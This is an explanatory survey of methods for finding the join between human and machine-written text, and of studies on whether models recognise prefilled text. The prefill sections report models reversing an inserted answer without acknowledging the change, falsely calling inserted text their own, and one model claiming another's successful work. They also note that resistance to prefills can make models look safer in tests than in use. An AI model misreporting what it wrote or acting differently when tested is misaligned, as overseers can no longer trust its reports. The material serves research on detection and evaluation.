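### Which reasons proved reliable

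The reasons players gave are more useful here than their overall accuracy, because each reason has an average score. The three most common reasons were also reliable, averaging between 2.53 and 2.57 points. These were that the sentence contained an error of common sense or logic, was irrelevant to what came before, or contradicted an earlier sentence. Bad grammar was the least reliable reason by a clear margin, at 1.78, and "generic" language was also a poor guide.

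This is easy to understand for grammar, at least in the stories, because their amateur authors make many grammatical mistakes too. One player gave the opposite reason, that the grammar "substantially improves from the previous sentences". That is a break of style in the strict sense, because the player compared the sentence with the prefix instead of with a standard of good English. Other players noticed that a speech switched between "Mr." and "President" Clinton, or that a line didn't rhyme like the rest.

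The kinds of fault varied by genre. Players cited common-sense errors for 26% of the recipes but only 10% of the stories and news articles. They complained more of irrelevance in stories and of generic language in news. The news continuations did introduce fewer new names of people, places and organisations than real articles, but the players don't seem to have used this clue.

Readers were probably responding more to sense and topic than to style. For the presidential speeches, the researchers gave CTRL its "Politics" label half the time and a random label otherwise, and players scored 2.17 in both cases. Text generated with a label for horror fiction was no easier to detect. Either the prefix affected the text more than the label did, so the styles hardly differed, or readers didn't notice the difference.

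### Perplexity, sentence by sentence

Software can measure how predictable each sentence is to a language model, which readers can't see. Except under pure sampling, model text usually has lower perplexity than human text, so perplexity should drop at the join.

Kushnareva, Gaintseva and colleagues (2023), in *AI-generated text boundary detection with RoFT*, tested this on the texts from the game, known as RoFT. They also made a second set in which GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, continued the same openings. They used a small language model to calculate the average and spread of the tokens' log probabilities in each sentence. A simple classifier then used the values for all ten sentences to predict which sentence came first after the join.

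For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model that processes the whole text at once, to predict the first machine-written sentence directly. In this table, "near" means the prediction was at most one sentence away from the correct one.

| Method | RoFT, exact | RoFT, near | GPT-3.5, exact | GPT-3.5, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, best version | 49.6% | 79.7% | 54.6% | 79.0% |
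| Perplexity from Phi-1.5 | 29.7% | 55.0% | 50.8% | 74.1% |
| Perplexity from Phi-2 | 35.4% | 58.3% | 48.4% | 70.3% |
| Perplexity from Llama 2 7B | 22.3% | 42.0% | 41.5% | 65.0% |
| Sentence length only | 14.6% | 33.4% | 25.7% | 46.2% |
| GPT-4, asked directly | 6.4% | 22.0% | 9.1% | 25.0% |
| Human players | 22.6% | 40.3% | | |

The average squared error on RoFT, counted in sentences, was 2.6 for RoBERTa and 13.9 for the players. The comparison is unfair to the players, who had to decide before seeing the rest of the text and earned nothing for guessing too early.

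Phi-1.5 did better than Llama 2 7B despite having far fewer parameters. Kushnareva and colleagues point out that Phi-1.5's training data included text from GPT-3.5, which may lead it to assign especially high probabilities to GPT-3.5's sentences. If so, the best tool for finding a model's text may be a small model with similar training data.

Perplexity also changes within human writing. Human stories tended to have two or three peaks, for instance at a plot twist. Software can mistake the fall after a peak for the join, much as an author's own change of section can be mistaken for one. RoBERTa made a similar mistake without using perplexity, often placing the join at the fifth or sixth sentence of a story that was human-written at that point.

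The rounds with two spliced news articles produced the reverse error. Players found those joins more easily than any others, but the perplexity method did worst on them when its training data contained no such cases. The method detects changes of source, so it can't recognise a break of topic between two human texts, where there is no reason for perplexity to drop and stay low.

Accuracy also fell on some new genres. When the researchers trained the detectors on three genres and tested them on recipes, RoBERTa's accuracy was 53.7% on the familiar genres and 14.8% on recipes, while the perplexity method with Phi-1.5 fell from 60.4% to 24.1%. Recipes often contain numbered steps, and RoBERTa tended to classify them as machine-written from the start. With short stories as the new genre, however, the perplexity method improved from 48.7% to 56.1%.

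### Labelling every word

A classifier can also label each token as human or machine, and the first token labeled machine marks the join. This method can find joins inside a sentence. The usual measure is the mean absolute error, the average distance in words between the predicted join and the real one.

In *M4GT-Bench*, Wang, Mansurov and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark of this kind from student essays and reviews of scientific papers. People wrote the opening of each text, up to half of it, and ChatGPT, GPT-4 or a Llama 2 model wrote the rest. The table shows the errors of DeBERTa-v3, the better of the two classifiers they tested, after training on reviews only. The full test set also contains essays, and text from models that were not in the training data.

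| Machine text in the training data | Reviews by Llama 2 7B | Reviews by ChatGPT | Full test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.7 words | 24.6 words | 32.4 words |
| ChatGPT | 15.0 words | 2.5 words | 19.7 words |
| Both | 0.6 words | 2.6 words | 15.6 words |

An average error of under one word is suspiciously low, since many continuations should begin with a word that a person could have written. Examples from Voznyuk and Konovalov, who worked with data of the same kind, may help explain it. In some of their texts, the model's part begins with three double quotation marks. Others contain a long list in which every line begins "learning skills", or a JSON record of a paper's title and abstract. A classifier can find such joins without learning anything about style, and what it learns is of little use on text from a model that doesn't make the same mistakes.

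The competition was part of SemEval-2024, the 2024 round of an annual series of contests in language processing. The top entry had an average error of 15.68 words. Voznyuk and Konovalov reduced this to 13.38 by using a larger version of DeBERTa-v3 and more training data, which they made by cutting several shorter texts from each original. Each shorter text contained a few sentences on either side of the join, so the position of the join varied more in the training data.

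The same model had an error of 2.54 words on the development set, which contained only reviews. On the test set, it missed the join by more than 100 tokens in 276 texts, 201 of them student essays. The essays contained many spelling and punctuation mistakes, while the training texts were more formal.

### Finding a change point

A single sentence often contains too little information to classify. Zeng, Sha and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automatic Boundary Detection for Human-AI Collaborative Hybrid Essay in Education*, illustrate this with a seven-sentence essay whose last four sentences came from ChatGPT. GPTZero, a commercial detector, gave the essay a 51% chance of being machine-written but marked none of its sentences as machine-written. Zeng's team therefore compared groups of neighbouring sentences. They represented each sentence's content and style as a list of numbers, averaged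 these lists over a few sentences on each side of every possible join, and chose the join where the two averages differed most. For essays with one join, averaging over more sentences worked better.

*Change-point detection* applies the same idea to any series of measurements. Suppose that a text has eight sentences of equal length, a model wrote the last four, and a detector gives the sentences these invented scores, where a higher score suggests a machine:

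1, 1, 5, 1, 4, 6, 5, 5

A person wrote the third sentence, but it is bland, so the largest jumps between neighbouring scores come just before and just after it. A program that looked only for jumps would put the join in the wrong place. A change-point method tries every cut and adds up the squared differences between each score and the average on its side of the cut. With a cut after the fourth sentence, the averages are 2 and 5. The squared differences add up to 1 + 1 + 9 + 1 = 12 on the left and 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2 on the right, for a total of 14.

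| Cut after sentence | No cut | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining squared error | 32.0 | 24.9 | 15.3 | 25.5 | 14.0 | 15.9 | 26.0 | 29.4 |

The correct cut only narrowly beats the one just before the bland sentence, so one more misleading score could have changed the result.

The method also has to decide whether to cut at all. Any cut reduces the error or leaves it the same, so the number of cuts needs a penalty. One rule is to choose the number of cuts, k, that gives the smallest value of

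n ln(R / n) + 10(k + 1)

where n is the number of sentences and R is the remaining error. For the eight sentences, this gives 21.1 with no cut and 24.5 with one, so the method would reject the correct cut and report no join. If the text were twice as long, with each score occurring twice in a row, the values would be 32.2 and 29.0, and the method would accept it. The same difference in scores is more convincing when it lasts longer.

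### LA-CPD and the state of the art in 2026

That penalty is the one in LA-CPD, a method that Yang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *LA-CPD*, published in September 2026. Its detector uses two copies of a small Google model, Gemma-3-1B. The researchers trained one copy to give higher scores to machine-written sentences and left the other unchanged. The score of a sentence is

Σ (aₜ − μₜ) / √(Σ σₜ²)

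Here aₜ is the log probability that the trained copy assigns to the actual token at position t, and μₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance that this log probability would have if that token were sampled from the unchanged copy. A high score therefore means the sentence is more predictable than a typical sample from a model.

LA-CPD then searches for the best set of up to three cuts. Long sentences count for more because their scores are more stable. The method also adds a reward for each cut, based on how much the average score differs between the six sentences before it and the six after it. Without this reward, the share of sentences labeled correctly fell from 79.6% to 71.5%. Finally, the method sorts the segments into two groups and labels the high-scoring group machine and the low-scoring group human. If it finds no cut, it labels the whole text human.

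In the main test, the researchers had GPT-5.5 continue stories and news articles or fill gaps in them. They told it to match the topic, style and tone of the human text, which should make the joins harder to find. The table gives the share of sentences the method labelled correctly and an F1 score for whole machine-written passages. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and falls both when the method misses passages and when it reports false ones. A passage counts as found if the text shared by the real and predicted passages is more than half of the text they cover together. The last column gives the F1 score when the researchers told the method how many joins to look for.

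| Type of document | Sentences right | F1 | F1, number of joins known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human only | 90.7% | | |
| One join, between sentences | 79.1% | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| One join, inside a sentence | 81.7% | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Machine passage between human ones | 71.4% | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Three joins | 75.0% | 0.56 | 0.68 |

LA-CPD was no less accurate when the join fell inside a sentence, partly because the method and its scores use only whole sentences. It can locate roughly where the machine took over, but not the exact word. The result is consistent with a single mixed sentence being hard to classify, since the many sentences on either side provide most of the evidence. A machine passage with human text on both sides was much harder to find, even when the method was given the number of joins.

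Labelling each sentence only by its own score did far worse, with 59.8% of sentences right overall and an F1 of 0.09. TextTiling, a 1997 method that looks for places where the vocabulary changes, did surprisingly well. In texts with one join between sentences, it labelled 83.9% of sentences correctly, more than LA-CPD did, though its F1 was a little lower at 0.73. It relied on the Gemma scores to decide which side of the join the machine wrote. Its success still suggests that a change of vocabulary at the join remains a useful clue, even though GPT-5.5 was told to keep to the topic and style.

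Yang and colleagues also tried the method on three sets of about 100 texts each that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had continued. F1 was 0.92 for news and 0.65 for stories, but only 0.04 for passages from SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions based on Wikipedia. Claude continued the texts in all three sets, so the difference can't be due to Claude alone.

When the method was given the number of joins, its F1 on the same SQuAD passages rose to 0.92, so the sentence scores were not the main problem either. Without that number, it must usually have found no join and labelled the whole passage human. The penalty in the worked example may be the reason, because SQuAD passages tend to be short, and with only a few sentences on each side, even a clear difference in scores doesn't justify a cut.

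## Whether models recognise text they did not write

Software found the join more often than students did, partly by using a language model's probabilities. A model computes such probabilities itself when it continues a text, so it might be able to detect that it did not write the opening.

The question makes most sense for a prefill, which is text that someone else places in a chat model's own turn. The model keeps no record of which tokens its sampler picked and which a person supplied. If a prefill matched word for word what the model would have written, the model's internal state would be the same as if it had written the text itself. As Lindsey (2026) notes in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, the model can only estimate how likely it was to produce that text.

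A model can react to a prefill in two ways. *Detection* means that the model reports, when asked, that it did not write the text. *Resistance* means that the model moves away from the prefill's position and back towards its usual answer, whether or not it mentions the source.

### Tea or coffee

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) measured both reactions in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They used harmless questions such as "Tea or coffee?" because a model that refuses to continue a plan to seize power may be reacting to the plan rather than to who wrote it. They put each of 1,527 questions to a model in seven wordings and kept only those it answered the same way every time, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5.

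They then inserted text arguing for the option the model usually rejected. It took one of three forms:

- **Thinking:** the start of some written reasoning, cut off in the middle of a sentence.
- **Direct answer:** the first 15 to 30 words of a reply, also cut off.
- **Past round:** a complete earlier reply, after which the user asked for one final answer.

After the model had responded, the researchers asked whether all its earlier text was its own. It had to answer "me" or "not me" at once, without reasoning. They scored the answers by balanced accuracy:

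½ × (share of inserted texts flagged + share of genuine texts accepted)

A model that always answers "me" scores 50%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 55% and 68%, depending on the type of insertion. It never flagged its own untouched text, so it caught about 9% to 35% of the insertions. The last two columns of this table show how often detection occurred without resistance and vice versa.

| Inserted text | Flagged | Flagged, but kept the inserted answer | Not flagged, but dropped the inserted answer |
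|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Direct answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Past round | 9% | 4% | 28% |

One prefill praised colour-coded folders and stopped at "in ways that text labels simply". Claude finished the sentence seamlessly with "cannot match", but then reversed the position by writing, "Actually, I'd lean toward text labels". A reader would probably assume the writer had changed their mind. About 63% of Claude's reversals contained a phrase like "actually" or "on reflection", and in 40% Claude changed sides without acknowledging it.

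The detection rates depend heavily on the question. Claude's balanced accuracy on inserted thinking rose to 96% when it could reason before answering. Accuracy fell when the question didn't mention tampering. Four of the eight models tested, including Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek V3, almost never flagged anything when asked the standard question.

### Style and preference

In the main experiment, the tested model had written the inserted text itself, in a separate conversation where the researchers told it which side to argue. "Not me" was still the right answer, because the model hadn't produced the text in the conversation it was asked about, but the wording was close to its own. To test the effect of style, Wang and colleagues had other models reword the insertions while keeping the arguments.

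Foreign wording multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7 for Claude Opus 4.5, 5.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 22.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but had almost no consistent effect on resistance. Resistance depended on the model's preference. In all eight models, text that argued against the model's usual choice instead of for it multiplied the odds of resistance by between 6.5 and 32. Resistance is therefore weak evidence that a model has recognised text it did not write, since a model is unlikely to abandon a position it would have taken anyway.

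The link between style and detection doesn't hold for every model. Rewording insertions didn't change how often Gemini 3 Flash detected them, and it was more sensitive to the opinion expressed. Some other models detected only much greater changes of style. Gemma 3 27B flagged 1% of insertions in capital letters, 33% in pirate dialect and 96% in "uwu" speech, an internet style full of stutters and baby talk. DeepSeek V3 flagged fewer than 8% of even the "uwu" insertions.

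Resistance and detection diverged further on questions about ethics and AI behaviour. With inserted thinking, Claude Opus 4.5's resistance rose from 49% to 87%, while its balanced accuracy at detection fell from 67% to 53%. In one case, the inserted reply called it immoral to wake a niece for school. Claude reversed that verdict but described the earlier answer as its own overthinking.

### Clues that have little to do with authorship

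When Wang and colleagues let Claude explain its "not me" answers, it cited an unusual structure in 97% of its explanations for inserted thinking, mainly a visible tag that marks the start of reasoning. The researchers had added the tag because closed models don't let users write in their hidden reasoning. The tag alone is probably not enough to trigger detection, since the untouched answers shown in the paper also contain it. For the other two kinds of insertion, Claude most often cited a voice unlike its own. Claude wrote each explanation after giving its verdict, so the explanation may not reflect what caused the verdict.

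The researchers also asked models whether they had written longer transcripts of programming sessions and conversations. The testing software had added tags of encoded data to messages from GPT-5.2. Its transcript viewer didn't show these tags, but the models received them, and Claude Opus 4.5 cited them as evidence of tampering. Removing the tags shifted Claude Opus 4.5's answers by 24 percentage points on chat logs, and by 8.5 points in the opposite direction on programming tasks.

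Some models also tended to claim successful work as their own. After reading a session in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed a bug and the tests passed, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "me" and added, "I remember the whole thinking process." Claude Opus 4.6 instead disowned nearly every programming session, including most of its own successful ones. Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of transcripts in which an AI agent misbehaved, but the researchers had no such transcripts by Claude itself for comparison, so the high rate is little evidence that the model could tell other models' text from its own.

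To remove some of these differences, they gave 14 models the same 198 conversations, sometimes with one of the assistant's messages replaced. The models rated how likely it was that a given message came from a different source. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, rating a replaced message as more likely to come from a different source than an original one 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Which model had written the replacement made little difference. The original messages came from existing collections, so the task was to find the odd message out, which doesn't require a model to know its own writing.

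Identifying exactly which sentences were foreign was harder. In one example, all 13 sentences of a message were replacements, but Claude Sonnet 4 picked out only the last. Some weaker models scored better on this task, but a model could score well by marking every sentence, since the researchers usually replaced the whole message.

Every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its responses when simply asked to continue. In a conversation about a Holocaust denier, the researchers replaced one message with a passage about a software tool called LangChain. Claude Sonnet 4 put the chance of tampering at 100% when asked, but when not asked, it carried on as if the passage weren't there. Developers such as Anthropic use prefills in safety tests, and a model that recognises or resists the inserted text may look safer in the test than it would be in use.

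### More certainty after its own words

A model's probabilities can also show a reaction that it doesn't report. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured the *entropy* of each prediction:

H = −Σ p ln p

The sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary, and p is each token's probability. Entropy is zero when the model is certain, 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely and 2.30 when ten are. For the chat version of Llama-3.1-70B, the median entropy was 0.02 on its own replies and 1.74 on ordinary web text, which is about the entropy of a choice between six equally likely tokens.

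Those two kinds of text differ in many ways, so the researchers also had five chat models answer the same 20 prompts and measured each model's entropy on all the answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The gap was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and between 0.1 and 0.4 in those with about 70 billion.

The base version of Llama-3.1-70B showed no such gap, but the text it read came from the chat version. A test of OLMo-3 32B is more convincing because each version read its own output. The base model showed almost no gap. A gap appeared after training on example responses, but only for text in the assistant's turn. Training on preferences between responses extended the gap to text outside that turn.

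Part of the explanation seems to be surprise. A token's surprise, S, is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave it. The researchers added single tokens to a text and compared the entropy before (H) and after (H′):

(H′ − H) / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

When a token is more surprising than the model expected, its next prediction becomes less certain. This effect was about as strong in chats as in web text. After a token exactly as surprising as expected, the model's certainty barely changed in web text but rose sharply in chats. Changing the model's internal activity to indicate more surprise also made its predictions less certain. Another writer's text usually surprises the model more than its own does, which could explain much of the gap in certainty between the two, even if the model doesn't represent who wrote them.

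### Checking the text against earlier internal states

Explicit reports of prefilling seem to work differently. G. and Lindsey asked Llama to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, and began its reply with "Haggis is". They told the model to finish the answer and then report whether someone else had written the beginning. On five topics where this worked reliably, the model assigned a probability of 56% to 99% to the answer "prefilled".

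They then replaced the stored internal results for the user's request with those for a request to describe haggis. The probability fell below 1% on four topics and to 16% on the fifth. The swap worked even when they made it after the answer was complete, just before the verdict. The part of the change along the model's internal measures of surprise and entropy did not affect the verdict, so detection must have relied on something else.

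They interpret this to mean that the model stores an intended topic while reading the request, then compares it with the answer. The model does seem to choose a topic early, since the chat version settled on the same few topics much more often than the base version did. But the swap changed the request along with any intention. If the model in effect reads "Describe haggis", an answer about haggis is the right one. The result shows that the verdict depends on comparing the answer with the stored request, but not that the stored information is an intention.

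Lindsey had earlier tried a more targeted change on Claude models. He asked Claude to read a sentence and say what word came to mind, then replaced its reply with a random word such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, Claude usually said it was an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test, but added the pattern of internal activity associated with bread while Claude read the original sentence. Claude then said more often that it had meant the word, and sometimes made up a reason.

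Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, the matching pattern reduced these apologies more than an unrelated one did. Adding the matching pattern after the reply had no similar effect. Claude's judgement therefore depended partly on its internal state before the reply, and not just on whether "bread" looked odd in the text. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Lindsey calls such abilities highly unreliable, and a single random word is a much more obvious insertion than a paragraph of plausible prose.

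### Self-recognition or surface cues

Any careful reader could use a stray tag or a sudden change of tone to spot text the model did not write. Self-recognition in a stronger sense would require information that only the model has, such as its own predictions or earlier internal states. *Prefill awareness*, an earlier forum post by four of Wang's co-authors (Africa, Souly and colleagues), describes the ability as inconsistent and shallow.

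*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports the least evidence that models can recognise who wrote a text. Ten models had to say which of the ten had written a given text, and they were right 10% to 11% of the time, when guessing would give 10%. For the longer texts, 98% of the answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. The models seemed to associate good writing with famous names. However, naming an author also requires knowledge of the candidates. GPT-5 once ruled itself out because it reasoned that GPT-5 hadn't been released yet.

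Earlier studies had found models to be better at recognising their own text. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes one in which the chat version of Llama 3 8B recognised its own text and the base version did poorly. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, trace much of the disagreement to how researchers ask the question. They tested 21 models on summaries, conversations, safety questions and code. Models did better when choosing between two texts than when judging one, and better when the texts were in the user's message than when they appeared as the model's own turns.

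They also found that models tend to identify as their own whichever text they rate higher. Models' answers about which text was theirs closely matched their answers about which was better, and models often did worse than chance against stronger rivals. This preference doesn't explain all the results, because with two texts in the user's message, 21 of 23 model configurations had an estimated accuracy above chance against an equally strong rival. With a single text in the model's own turn, the closest case to a prefill, 8 of 12 were above chance, and all 12 were within five percentage points of it. The researchers didn't control for length or correctness, so surface cues could account for some of the remaining above-chance accuracy.

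The experiments on internal states are the best evidence that models use more than surface cues, but they involve very short insertions and simple requests. In longer and more natural texts, most of the detection that researchers have explained comes from style, formatting or quality. A useful test would be whether a model finds insertions in its own conversations more often than an equally capable outsider reading the same text. The 198 shared conversations come close to such a test, but none of the 14 models had written the originals.

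## What each cue is worth as evidence of machine authorship

Someone who has only a finished text can't inspect a model's internal states, but can look for loops, runaway lists, stray formats and sudden changes of voice. The case for treating these failures as evidence of machine authorship rests on three premises:

- Machine-written texts contain the failures more often than human texts do.
- The failures occur under every common sampler and survive light editing.
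- A reader or a program can recognise them.

Even if all of this is true, a failure can be weak evidence of machine authorship, because its weight depends on how much more common it is in machine text than in human text.

### How far one loop moves the odds

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

odds after seeing a loop = odds before × P(loop | machine) / P(loop | human)

The *likelihood ratio* is the share of machine texts that contain a cue divided by the share of human texts that do. If a machine wrote 1% of the texts in a collection, the odds that a given text is machine-written are 1 to 99. Kwon and Zou found a long verbatim loop in 6.8% of texts from open models. If that rate holds for the machine texts in this collection, and we assume that 0.1% of human texts contain such a loop, the likelihood ratio is 68. Finding a loop then raises the odds to 68 to 99, and the probability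 of machine authorship from 1% to about 41%. In a collection of 100,000 texts, these rates would give 68 looping machine texts and 99 looping human ones.

The absence of a loop barely changes the probability of machine authorship, because most machine texts don't loop either. It multiplies the odds by 93.2/99.9, or 0.93, which lowers the probability from 1% to 0.93%.

The result depends heavily on the assumed rates, as this table shows.

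| Case | Machine texts with a loop | Human texts with a loop | Likelihood ratio | Probability, starting from 1% | Probability, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 6.8% | 0.1% | 68 | 41% | 99% |
| Higher human rate | 6.8% | 0.28% | 24 | 20% | 96% |
| Chat models in ordinary use | 0.12% | 0.1% | 1.2 | 1.2% | 55% |
| Song lyrics | 6.8% | 10% | 0.68 | 0.7% | 40% |

Holtzman and colleagues found the higher human rate in web text, using a looser definition of a loop (three copies at the end). The 10% for song lyrics is invented. If people repeat a line five times in a row more often than models do, a loop is slight evidence for a human author.

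### Why 6.8% is too high for ordinary use

The figure comes from models running without a chat template. With a template, models usually reply to the same openings with a short question, which leaves little room for a loop.

In ordinary use, loops probably appear in no more than roughly 0.12% of texts, and at that rate a loop is hardly evidence of machine authorship. Cheng and colleagues' chat models reached a 4,000-token limit in at most 0.12% of texts on any task. More than 96% of Kwon and Zou's loops ran to the limit, so if loops behave the same way with a template, very few texts that ended on their own should contain one. The estimate combines different models and tasks, and it doesn't cover reasoning models, which loop much more often at low temperatures.

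Editing makes loops even rarer. A person who pastes a chatbot's answer into an essay will probably notice 200 copies of one sentence, and can easily delete them. Loops are more likely to survive where nobody reads the output before publication, as on an automated website. A loop may be good evidence of machine authorship there, but it also suggests that nobody was trying to hide that authorship.

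Milder repetition is also less distinctive than it used to be. *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), a collection of over six million machine-written texts for testing detectors, gives each source a repetitiveness score. Human texts scored 7.6. The base version of the open model MPT-30B scored 22.1, but its chat version scored only 5.4, lower than the human texts. For Mistral 7B, the score fell from 19.1 for the base version to 9.2 for the chat version. The assumption that machines repeat themselves more than people do is therefore much safer for base models than for chat models.

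Repetition can still be useful evidence across a large collection of documents. *Unsupervised and Distributional Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2021) found that long word sequences recur more often in machine text than in human text, although any single repeat is very weak evidence. Its method treats documents that contain such repeats as provisional examples of machine text, trains classifiers on them and adds up the classifiers' scores. This could identify a batch of generated product descriptions, but it doesn't help a teacher judge a single essay.

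### Human texts that look like failures

People also write repetitive text. The Beatles' "Hey Jude" ends with the same line sung over and over, so a lyric sheet that writes it out in full contains a verbatim loop by any of the definitions used so far. So does a service book that prints all forty repetitions of "Lord, have mercy" in the Orthodox Hours. Psalm 136 is less extreme because each of its 26 verses has new words before the refrain. A litany that follows each saint's name with "pray for us" has the same form as Qwen's list of concepts it might mention, with one element changing each time.

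Legal and commercial documents resemble soft loops for a more practical reason. A lease may repeat a clause for every room, changing only the room's name, because different wording could suggest a different meaning. Form letters and safety notices also share whole paragraphs with thousands of other documents. A program that counts near-duplicate lines can't distinguish these from a list that has run out of content, but a reader who knows the genre usually can.

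Some repetition in human texts is accidental. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) describes a scan of 1,882 Russian documents for repeated sentences. In at least five human-written documents, such sentences made up over a fifth of the text. Four were news articles in which blocks of sentences recurred at regular intervals, and the researchers classed this repetition as a defect. The fifth, written to attract search engines, contained one sentence 23 times, which they judged legitimate. Other sentences usually separated the copies, so Kwon and Zou's rule, which requires consecutive copies, would miss most or all of these cases. A looser rule would catch more machine texts but also flag more human documents like these.

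Stray formatting can suggest either a human or a machine author. When web pages are stripped of their HTML code, menu items and captions can end up in the middle of a sentence. *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues, 2019) found that such debris often led readers to mistake human text for a machine's. In the M4GT-Bench study by Wang and colleagues, however, readers treated odd line breaks and missing paragraph divisions as signs of a human author, because the human texts had come from scraped pages and the machine texts hadn't. The researchers had already removed some of this debris, such as rows of commas at the start of lines in WikiHow articles, from part of their data so that software wouldn't learn to rely on it.

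Dugan and colleagues cite research showing that detectors are biased against non-native writers of English, say their own results support it, and oppose using detectors to punish anyone. A plausible reason for the bias is that writers with smaller vocabularies choose more predictable words, and many detectors treat predictable text as machine-written. A low average error rate can hide this bias. In a hypothetical test where 2% of the human texts came from non-native writers, if a detector wrongly flagged one in 200 of those texts and no other human texts, its overall false-positive rate would be 0.01%. Detectors therefore need separate tests on the groups of people whose writing they will be used to check.

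### Cues without a measured rate

Nobody seems to have measured likelihood ratios for the other failures in ordinary continuations, so their value has to be judged without them. A runaway list is probably weaker evidence than a verbatim loop, since people also pad lists. JSON in the middle of a memoir would be strong evidence that something had gone wrong, but the cause could be a publishing system rather than a language model.

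Leftover code such as "turn0search0" is close to proof that some of the text passed through ChatGPT, because a person is very unlikely to type it by accident. But someone may have copied only a link or passage from there and written the rest of the article themselves.

A partial token at the join leaves text like "Hello worl", which looks like a typing error. People make so many typing errors that one is very weak evidence of machine authorship. A break in style or topic is better evidence that the source changed, but the new source isn't necessarily a machine.

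Several cues together are stronger evidence than one, but multiplying their likelihood ratios is correct only if the cues are independent given the author. For example, a chatbot's sign-off repeated fifty times is both a loop and a missed ending, but counting it as two independent cues would exaggerate the evidence because the missed ending may well have caused the loop.

Readers also disagree about what they see. In the game about finding the join, Dugan and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Players reached only 0.25 overall, and the best tenth reached 0.40. So readers can recognise a long loop, but they recognise a subtle break much less reliably.

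### Fooling people or fooling classifiers

Choosing a sampler to avoid these failures involves a trade-off, which Ippolito's team identified in GPT-2 Large. They generated 192-token passages with three samplers, starting each passage from a single word of human text, and trained a classifier based on the language model BERT to separate these passages from web text. University students who had worked through ten examples judged a smaller set.

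| Sampler | Classifier correct | Students correct |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 40 | 88% | 64% |
| Top-p, p = 0.96 | 81% | 77% |
| Pure sampling | 79% | 71% |

Guessing would give 50%. Top-k fooled the students most often and the classifier least often. It excludes the unlikely words that lead to noticeable nonsense, but it also overuses common words, which people don't notice. When top-k had no human word to start from, 500 words made up about 80% of its first generated tokens. The other samplers and human writers needed at least 1,100 words to reach that share. With only 50 passages per sampler, the difference between the students' scores for top-p and pure sampling may be noise.

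Long loops are an exception to the trade-off, since anyone can see them even though they come from favouring probable words too strongly. The trade-off applies to a sampler that favours probable words enough to avoid nonsense but is random enough to avoid loops. Most chatbots use roughly this kind of sampler.

Classifiers rely on statistical traces that do not carry over well from one sampler to another. A classifier trained on top-k text was right 90% of the time on other top-k text but 44% of the time on text from pure sampling, which is worse than guessing. Training on top-p text generalized better, with 78% to 81% accuracy on top-k, top-p and pure-sampling text. A classifier can evidently learn to recognize a particular sampler rather than machine text in general.

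Ippolito and colleagues deliberately limited the human-written prefix to one word. They argue that a longer prefix changes the task from judging how human a text sounds to judging how well it follows its opening. Even one word made detection harder, as a classifier given two tokens could identify top-k text about 90% of the time without the prefix but only about 65% of the time with it.

### What a repetition penalty does to detection

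RAID tested the effect of samplers on a larger scale, with eleven models and twelve detectors. Detectors give each text a score and label it machine-written if the score passes a threshold. Dugan and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it would wrongly flag 5% of human texts, then counted how many machine texts it caught. ZeroGPT couldn't meet this standard because its false-positive rate never fell below 16.9%.

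Text generated with greedy decoding was easier to detect than text generated with pure sampling. Adding a multiplicative repetition penalty of 1.2 reduced detection accuracy by up to 38 percentage points with either method. In the worst combinations, detection failed completely. On news articles, the detector Binoculars caught every text that GPT-4 wrote with greedy decoding, but only 0.1% of those that Mistral wrote with pure sampling and a penalty. The model and sampler also differ between these cases, so the penalty isn't responsible for the whole drop.

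The detectors may have been relying on repetition, but a repetition penalty also pushes a model towards less probable words throughout the text, which could also affect Binoculars because it works from word probabilities. Either way, most detectors in 2024 did not provide reliable evidence after a change of sampler. Edits made to avoid detection sharply reduced some detectors' accuracy, barely affected others and occasionally made a text easier to identify.

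### Detectors recognise the chat style

In RAID, GPTZero detected 95.6% of texts from the chat version of Mistral 7B but only 28.9% from the base version. The base version was more repetitive, so GPTZero can't have been relying mainly on repetition.

*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly on continuations of human text. Base and chat versions of the same open models continued openings of up to about 100 tokens from news articles, stories, opinion pieces, college essays and scientific abstracts. The study used the same sampler for both and kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human original. It also filtered degenerate text out of the base models' output.

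| Detector | Base-model continuations flagged | Chat-model continuations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 9.2% | 98.5% |
| GPTZero | 2.9% | 84.5% |

Chat models rarely show the classic failures, but their polished style identifies them as machines. Base models are the most prone to loops and spurious formats, but when their output is clean, these detectors usually miss it, so neither kind of evidence helps much. A "human" verdict from Pangram on such a text would multiply the odds of machine authorship by about 0.91, so it is only slightly more informative than the absence of a loop.

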